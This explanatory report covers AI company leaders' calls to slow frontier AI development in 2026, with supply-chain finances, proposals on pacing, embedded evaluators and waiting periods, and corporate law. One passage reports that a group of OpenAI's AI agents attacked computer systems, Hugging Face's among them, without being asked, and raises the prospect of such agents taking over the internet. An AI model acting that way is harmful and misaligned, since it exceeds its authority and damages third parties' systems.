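# When AI company leaders call for a slowdown: business interests and industry positions

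## The AI supply chain and the kinds of slowdown people ask for

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are large programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. These models can write prose and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies compete to make each generation more capable than the last. In September 2026 the heads of several of them publicly asked for this work to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Some of the firms they do business with disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia at the time of the calls, had suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk is also a sales pitch, according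 to *AI labs ask to be slowed* (Hsiao, 2026).

A slowdown would change how much everyone in this dispute sells, so it helps to know who pays whom.

### Following a dollar

Cursor, which sells subscriptions to a code editor with AI built in, began as a typical application firm, one that builds products on models it mostly buys from others. By the middle of 2026 its revenue was reportedly running at $2.7 billion a year, according to 鲍, in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But its gross margin was negative for a long time, meaning that serving customers cost more than they paid.

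The dollar next goes to a model company, a firm that trains the most capable general models. Cursor's early supplier was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and an employee familiar with the numbers said Cursor then accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

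Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. It spent $8.945 billion, or about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue, on computing power ("compute") and infrastructure.

Compute providers rent out the data-centre capacity on which model companies train and run their models. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one of the largest. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew by 39.3 per cent in the third quarter, to an annual rate of $184 billion. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports AWS sales of $45.98 billion for the quarter and an operating profit of $17.77 billion, about 39 per cent of sales.

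AWS has to buy machines before it can rent them out. Amazon as a whole spent $75.9 billion on capital investment in that same quarter, far more than AWS took in, and most of it was for AWS and AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on the earnings call that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

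The chips come mainly from Nvidia, which reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Of this, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the handful of giant cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Across its whole business, Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, the highest margin of any stage of the supply chain covered so far. Nvidia also has its own suppliers, including the makers of the memory that sits beside its processors. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion.

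These figures are company averages, so they do not trace a single dollar through the supply chain. AWS also hosts shops and banks unrelated to AI, and Anthropic rents from several providers. But the figures correctly show the direction of the payments and roughly who keeps the money.

Investors fund nearly every stage of the AI supply chain, because companies spend now and expect revenue later. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion in a year. Anthropic planned to raise money from public investors.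 Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan to offer 825 million shares at a preliminary price of $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion in total at the middle of that range.

Application firms and model companies earn money when people use existing models, while Nvidia earns most of its money when somebody builds new computing capacity. If AI use kept growing but companies put less effort into training bigger models, Cursor's revenue might barely change, but Nvidia's could suffer within a few quarters.

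### Firms in several layers at once

The chain would be easier to read if each company kept to its place in it. The three largest cloud companies do not.

| Firm | Product for users | Own models | Cloud business | Own AI chips | A model company it has backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, Gemini app | Gemini | Google Cloud | TPU | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Copilot | MAI | Azure | Maia | OpenAI |
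| Amazon | Alexa | Nova | AWS | Trainium | Anthropic |

Amazon has several interests in the AI supply chain, and they can conflict. It rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company, a stake that produced a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It also resells competing companies' models through its Bedrock service, and Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years. Amazon designs the Trainium chip too, and intends to offer it outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, which would put it in more direct competition with Nvidia. A slowdown that raised Anthropic's value and reduced its need for new machines would benefit Amazon as a shareholder but hurt its cloud business.

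Google both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while growth in its search business slowed to 12 per cent amid fears that AI was taking business from it. Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48 per cent, and investors also wanted proof that the Copilot assistant could bring in solid revenue. No single line of business explains the position that someone from one of these firms takes on a slowdown.

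Model companies are also moving into other parts of the supply chain. Anthropic sells its own coding product, Claude Code, which by February 2026 was bringing in about half a billion dollars a year more than Cursor, an Anthropic customer. Cursor has started to build models.

### Pause, pacing and ban

People use "slowdown" for at least three different requests.

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training or releasing models above a certain capability. The best-known call for one is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

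Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable. The word comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that opened the debate of September 2026. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

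A ban is a prohibition with no fixed end, and people usually propose it for AI far beyond human ability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement whose signatories wanted to prohibit the development of "superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement set no end date, and these conditions may never be met.

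Anyone who proposes a slowdown also has to answer three questions that these labels don't settle, and two people who both say "pause" can give opposite answers to all three.

To slow down, a company can stop training new models, stop using a finished model internally, or stop releasing it to customers. Outsiders tend to notice only the release. Internal use matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Amodei writes that this is starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, a company that withholds a model from the public but lets its own researchers use it has not necessarily slowed down.

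A slowdown can apply to one company, every company above a certain size, every company in a group of countries, or everyone. A rule can also bind compute providers, who can see who is renting very large numbers of chips.

The simplest end point for a slowdown is a set date. A slowdown could also end with a test result, an evaluator's approval, a vote, or a rival's decision to abandon it.

### A release delay and a training halt at the same company

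Anthropic's accounts show how much the answers matter. If a rule made every model company hold back finished models for three months, Anthropic would go on selling its existing ones. New versions tend to have lower prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts together reduced its revenue by about $600 million. A delay would postpone some of those price reductions. No rival could win over its customers with a better new model during the three months, and Anthropic's own engineers could keep working with the unreleased model. It is quite possible that Anthropic would gain from the delay, but not certain, because it would give up any extra sales the new model might have brought.

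If the rule stopped training, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put its largely non-cancellable compute commitments at $518 billion. By November its spending commitments of all kinds came to $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. If training takes a third of the company's compute spending, a share assumed here only for illustration, Anthropic would be paying about $1.5 billion a quarter, at the rate of the first half of 2026, for computing power it could not use for training.

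The loss would probably be smaller than that at first. Anthropic could use some of the idle machines to serve paying customers, and in the third quarter it was so short of capacity that it bought more at steep short-term prices. A halt of a few weeks might cost it little, but a two-year halt would leave it paying for data centres ordered for models it could not build, while the models it was selling became outdated.

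A release delay also becomes bad for a company if the rule binds only that company. If Anthropic alone held back its new model, for example, customers could move to OpenAI or Google.

### Alone, on condition, or together

That last point is the reason for separating three forms of restraint.

Unilateral restraint means that a company slows down whatever its competitors do. The company bears all the losses from slowing down, and AI development worldwide may not slow much if others carry on.

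Conditional restraint means slowing down only if rivals verifiably do the same. A company that offers this gives up almost nothing until somebody accepts. Verification is difficult because a company can train a model in a rented data centre without telling anyone. Embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's, could report whether the company was keeping its promise.

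Coordinated restraint means slowing down under a shared agreement or a law. It spreads the burden across competitors, but it needs a government, a treaty or a contract that competition law allows. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had this form in mind when he called for US regulation and an agreement between the United States and China.

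One speech can mix all three. Amodei's plan has a step that Anthropic takes alone, a step for companies in democratic countries and a step for the world. Anthropic's own step is to admit embedded evaluators, which opens the company to inspection but does not in itself slow anything down. A reader who remembers only that Anthropic made a "unilateral commitment" could easily mistake it for a unilateral slowdown.

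### Two separate questions about the callers

Whether a slowdown is a safety measure and whether it is a strategic retreat are questions that need separate answers, but many people present them as alternatives. For example, the headline on EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article reprinted from The Conversation, offers a choice between "a safety pause" and "a strategic retreat".

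One question is whether the call fits the commercial interests of the company making it, meaning its profits, share price and position against rivals. This is an economic question, and the answer depends on which slowdown the company has asked for. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its interests are therefore a little wider than an ordinary firm's, though its investors still want a return.

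The other question is what an observer can infer from the call about the company's beliefs or plans. If the call serves the company's interests, that discredits it much less than people often assume. A smoke alarm maker that lobbies for a law requiring an alarm in every home would profit from the law, but it may also be sincerely worried about fires, and may be right about them.

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten companies that fear AI would call for a slowdown, and that nine in ten companies without that fear would too, because the call is good for business. An observer who thought a company was 50 per cent likely to be afraid should think the same after hearing its call. If the call were expensive, so that only one in ten unafraid companies would make it, the observer should instead be 90 per cent sure that the company was afraid. A profitable call is therefore weak evidence of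 sincerity. It would be evidence of insincerity only if unafraid companies were more likely to make it than frightened ones, and a profit motive does not show that, because frightened companies want profits too.

The same reasoning applies to those who object to a slowdown. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold machines, but Huang may still believe every word of his criticism. People also don't always know whether their belief or their interest came first. Someone who has spent ten years building a business on an idea has had reason all that time to find it convincing.

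## What the heads of AI model companies have asked for

### Two appeals from outside the companies

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, but few ran a company whose work the pause would have stopped. Signatories from industry included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI. A few DeepMind researchers also signed, but their chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not, nor did Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

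The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. No company paused. That April, Altman told an audience that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter rather than agreeing to pause.

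Musk had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. It released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so under the letter's terms Musk could have built it during the pause, while OpenAI would have had to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. This doesn't prove that he signed in order to catch up, since he had warned publicly about AI for almost a decade.

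Two months after the letter, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit group. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not commit its signatories to any action.

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence had similar signatories. Wozniak signed again, and so did Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign, and this time neither did Musk. Not signing is weak evidence of what someone fears, because a person can fear superintelligence and still think a ban unworkable. Amodei held roughly that view as late as January 2026. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that he called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was fundamentally impossible, because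 autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

### June 2026: an expectation, then a testing law

Anthropic moved closer to a slowdown on 4 June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered a new essay from the company's in-house institute. The essay, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, mostly describes how much of Anthropic's research its Claude models now do. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

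They also describe a test that Anthropic repeats with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 it achieved a threefold speed-up on average, and by April 2026 about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude was still much weaker at deciding which problems deserve attention, and Favaro and Clark see this as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

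From this they conclude that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed for checking that developers elsewhere had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

That restraint depends on two conditions, and neither was met in June. The checking systems did not exist, and no rival had agreed. "Expect" is also a weaker word than "promise". Favaro and Clark acknowledge that several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that somebody would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides. They write that one lab pausing alone "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would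 mainly change which company is in front.

In their essay, Favaro and Clark wanted the means to pause, and said what Anthropic would probably do once it had them. Fortune (2026) overstated this request when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" as it prepared to go public. Developments Today's *Anthropic raises the brakes without slamming them* noted similarities between the essay and the 2023 debate. The essay and that year's open letter both call for verification, but the letter's signatories wanted developers to stop immediately.

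Six days later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for something else. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, under which developers disclose their safety procedures. He now wanted the United States to regulate the most advanced models somewhat as its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass through testing by a qualified third party. The testers would look at four dangers:

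- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated research that could make the other three worse

If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release.

This would slow down only companies that failed the tests, and even they could keep training models and using them internally. Amodei thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

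A total of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Like Favaro and Clark, they were asking for the ability to slow down, explaining that every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

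### What changed Amodei's mind by September

OpenAI spoke up shortly before Anthropic did. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed what is at stake. Amodei published his essay three days later, linking his phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' statement.

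Amodei gives two reasons for going beyond his June proposals. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. He writes that Anthropic has had similar but milder incidents, and that every company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

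He also explains why he did not want a pause in 2023. He judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability, he thinks they could use that time to make a disaster much less likely.

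If today's models are so worth studying, however, that is a reason to stop as well as to slow down. Amodei's case for slowing down rather than stopping rests on other beliefs, mainly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that delay postpones large benefits, such as cures for diseases. Someone who accepts his account of the danger but doubts that China would race ahead could reasonably ask for a full pause.

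His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier company takes in a standing team of embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators get office space, passes and computers, and may publish their findings. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did, and Amodei called on governments to make those companies match it.

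The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

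Every step that limits speed depends on somebody else. Puel calls Anthropic the first lab to commit to measures of this kind without coordination, but describes them as modest.

### Who agreed, and to what

Altman replied on the same Saturday. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a short post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduced. He called the evaluators, Amodei's first step, a great idea and said that OpenAI would admit them too. His post left out limits on the rate of progress and any dealings with China.

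Altman said much more the next day, Sunday, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* sets out the longer statement. Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a company otherwise could, and that this has a downside. He welcomed a federal framework but did not think companies needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before beginning the safety work. On this point he offered more than Amodei, who had tied the limits on speed to coordination.

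He revealed that OpenAI was already writing "safety cases", which are reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI prepares one before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model considerably more capable. This can slow a company down if it cancels or postpones runs when the argument is weak, but mostly adds paperwork if the company always finds the argument good enough.

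Altman also warned that a single company or country could gain extraordinary power through AI, a danger he ranked alongside loss of control. A slowdown that held back every company except the leader would make that danger worse.

Musk's full endorsement was "Dario is right," which could mean that he agreed with the diagnosis, the evaluators or the entire plan. It did not commit his company to anything. The open letter he signed in 2023 was more specific, asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

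*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down. Letting in outside evaluators is harder than agreeing to slow down, and that evening Constantin counted only two of the largest labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, as sharing a public commitment, leaving out Google DeepMind and Musk's company. Of the five leaders who supported a slower pace, including Amodei, only Amodei and Altman had said what their companies would do about it.

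### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. He wants any US law on frontier AI to contain at least five elements (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland (2026) quotes the first four at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
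2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
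5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model crossed certain thresholds of capability, the company could not train or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which include Anthropic. The November rules go well beyond Amodei's June proposals, which would let the government stop a company from selling a dangerous model, because they would also let it stop the company from building one or using it in its own laboratories.

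Amodei wants this law to be a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules and that a company that complies should still be liable when its carelessness causes harm.

The fourth principle, the most novel, is a wait before a company's researchers can use its new model. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days to begin with, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He calls the wait a control rod, after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, the company could still sell the new model if it met the other rules, and its researchers could keep using the old one.

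Because work continues with the old model, the time lost to the wait depends on how much better the new model is. If a new model let researchers work 20 per cent faster, for example, they could do 60 days of the old model's work in 50 days, so a 60-day wait would lose them 10 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 30. These losses add up over successive models, because each one arrives later than it otherwise would and is then subject to its own wait.

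Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months in total. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates agree well, but together they are little stronger evidence than one alone, because both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also describes his own estimate as highly uncertain.

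Gould and Bostock point out that four months is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. But they modelled only the waiting period. The fifth principle could delay a company for much longer if its safety work fell behind, or not at all if the regulator was easily satisfied. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over when to use it are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

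Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scornfully revises his earlier comparison of Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading Part 2, he decided that the slower speed should have been 85.

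### Not a pause campaign

Amodei writes in Part 2 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeats his worry about authoritarian states and his belief in AI's benefits, and adds that he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman had likewise said in September that by pacing he did not mean stopping.

Neither of these two men asks the whole industry to halt, so "pause campaign" describes their position only loosely, though each of their companies has at some point held back some of its own training. Lifland, by contrast, wants all AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume, slowly, only if China is determined to race regardless.

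The label suits Favaro and Clark's June essay a little better, since they said that Anthropic would probably pause under the right conditions. Amodei's November position does not quite contradict theirs, since they were describing a world with working verification and he may be judging the world as it is. But he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so better verification alone would not answer all his objections. A rival that wanted to accept the June offer today would have reason to ask whether it still stands.

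A few hours after Part 2 appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they suggested shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman's explanation that the limits would be relative to people and could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew.

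Amodei's waiting period would slow the growth of AI capabilities without limiting how far they could go. Altman and Brockman's proposal would set a limit that could be raised over time, which makes it closer to the 2025 statement that neither Altman nor Amodei signed. That statement opposed any superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied. Altman and Brockman would permit some now and more later, so much depends on who measures the gap between AI and human abilities, and who decides that confidence has grown enough to raise the limit.

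The table sets the requests side by side.

| Speaker | Request | Condition | Party bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 letter, including Musk | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A public, verifiable pause by every key developer, or a government moratorium | All AI labs |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement, with no head of a leading model company | Prohibit superintelligence | Lasts until there is broad scientific agreement and strong public support | Everyone |
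| Favaro and Clark, for Anthropic, June 2026 | Create the option to slow or pause | Anthropic expects to use it if verification exists and rivals verifiably do the same | Anthropic and its rivals together |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Test models, with government power to block release | Model exceeds a threshold of computing power | Developers of the largest models |
| Amodei, September 2026, step one | Admit embedded evaluators | None for Anthropic | Anthropic now, other frontier companies if governments require it |
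| Amodei, September 2026, step two | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Industry coordination with government support | Frontier companies in democracies |
| Amodei, September 2026, step three | Coordinate across the world | Authoritarian governments agree, and others can verify it | Governments |
| Altman, September 2026 | Slow down, admit evaluators, share safety standards | No need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption | OpenAI, with other labs encouraged to follow |
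| Musk, September 2026 | Agreed with Amodei | None stated | Nobody |
| Hassabis, September 2026 | Agreed with the call for pacing | None in Parekh's account | No firm named in that account |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Pass a law with five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress passes it | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limit how far superintelligence may exceed people | Limit rises with confidence in safety and with human abilities | Developers of superintelligence |

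## When slowing down serves a company's own interest

Anthropic lets in embedded evaluators and keeps to its 14-day wait whatever its rivals do, but most of the restraint Amodei has described would begin only once other companies or governments acted too. A commercial reason for this is that a slowdown that would badly hurt one company acting alone can leave all of them better off if they slow down together.

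Whether slowing down serves a company's interest also depends on what counts as its interest. That can mean profit over the next few quarters, or the company's value over many years, which a serious accident or a lost lead could destroy. It can also mean whatever the directors may lawfully pursue, which at Anthropic and OpenAI includes aims other than profit. The same decision can serve a company's interest in one of these senses and harm it in another.

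### Profit this quarter and value over decades

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost it much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

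Short-term capacity is the part of the computing bill that a company can most easily cut. If a slower pace had let Anthropic do without an eighth of it, the company would have made a small operating profit in the quarter. But some of that capacity presumably served paying customers, so giving it up would have reduced sales.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments under long-term contracts stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly, which they probably aren't, they would come to nearly $45 billion a year. The company's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs strong sales for a long time. A slowdown might save it a little money soon but could lower its long-run value if customers switched to a rival.

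Anthropic could pay for a delay of a few months. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that would fall due. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this estimate. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, or $15.5 billion without the donation charge. Even if it earned nothing for 90 days, which no release delay would cause, it would use up roughly that much, plus its spending on equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. Running out of money is less of a danger than losing customers who leave during the delay and don't come back.

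### What directors may lawfully pursue

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve the stockholders' long-run financial interests, but courts give them wide discretion over how. A board that holds back a product because an accident could ruin the company is protecting the stockholders' money, so the company needs no special legal form to allow it.

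The legal form matters when directors believe that slowing down is right even though it will make the stockholders poorer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider more than the price.

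Under sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law, directors of these corporations must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists all three on its cover. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Directors have no duty to maximise the value of the shares, as SoftwareSeni explains in a guide to the structure, and stockholders can sue over a failure to balance only if they hold 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth. Such a suit would be hard to win because the statute protects a director whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

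The law therefore lets Anthropic's directors choose safety over profit in a particular case but doesn't require it. They must balance the three interests, and the law doesn't rank them. Directors could also defend a decision to race by arguing that humanity is better off with a careful company in the lead, which is close to Anthropic's stated reason for existing. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors have much the same freedom.

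Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, discusses safety less dramatically than Amodei's essays do. Sharma reports that a team of Anthropic's specialists studies each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that such assessments may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The company is warning investors that safety may cost them money, but because it leaves each decision to be made case by case, it is not promising to put safety first.

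Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. As he reads it, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors therefore learned that the company needed what its chief executive wanted to slow down. A week later, Rijo reports, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

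Anthropic can consistently hold both positions if it believes that self-improvement is necessary in a race and dangerous for everyone. But in that case, its directors' freedom to slow down will matter most when slowing down alone is most expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, likewise told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

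Few people would face that test. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked as the company's outside counsel, describe this power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic has written that the trust could make sure leaders examine future models for catastrophic risks rather than putting "being the first to market above all other objectives". On most other matters the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. To enforce the trust's terms in court, an outside investor and any allies would need to hold at least 10 per cent of a defined class of voting shares for a year, according to Sharma.

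Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on for-profit companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Only three companies have ever done this, and Anthropic is one of them. Of the other two arrangements, one failed spectacularly and the other has already broken down once.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two model companies each decide, in every period, whether to race or slow down. The table shows one company's profit per period, and the same table applies to its rival. The numbers are invented to show the logic.

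| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 8 | 2 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 5 |

If both companies race, each makes 5, because they pay for expensive training runs and quickly cut the price of each model as the next one arrives. If both slow down, each saves some of that money, sells its models for longer, and makes 8. A company that races alone wins customers from its rival and makes 10, leaving the rival with 2.

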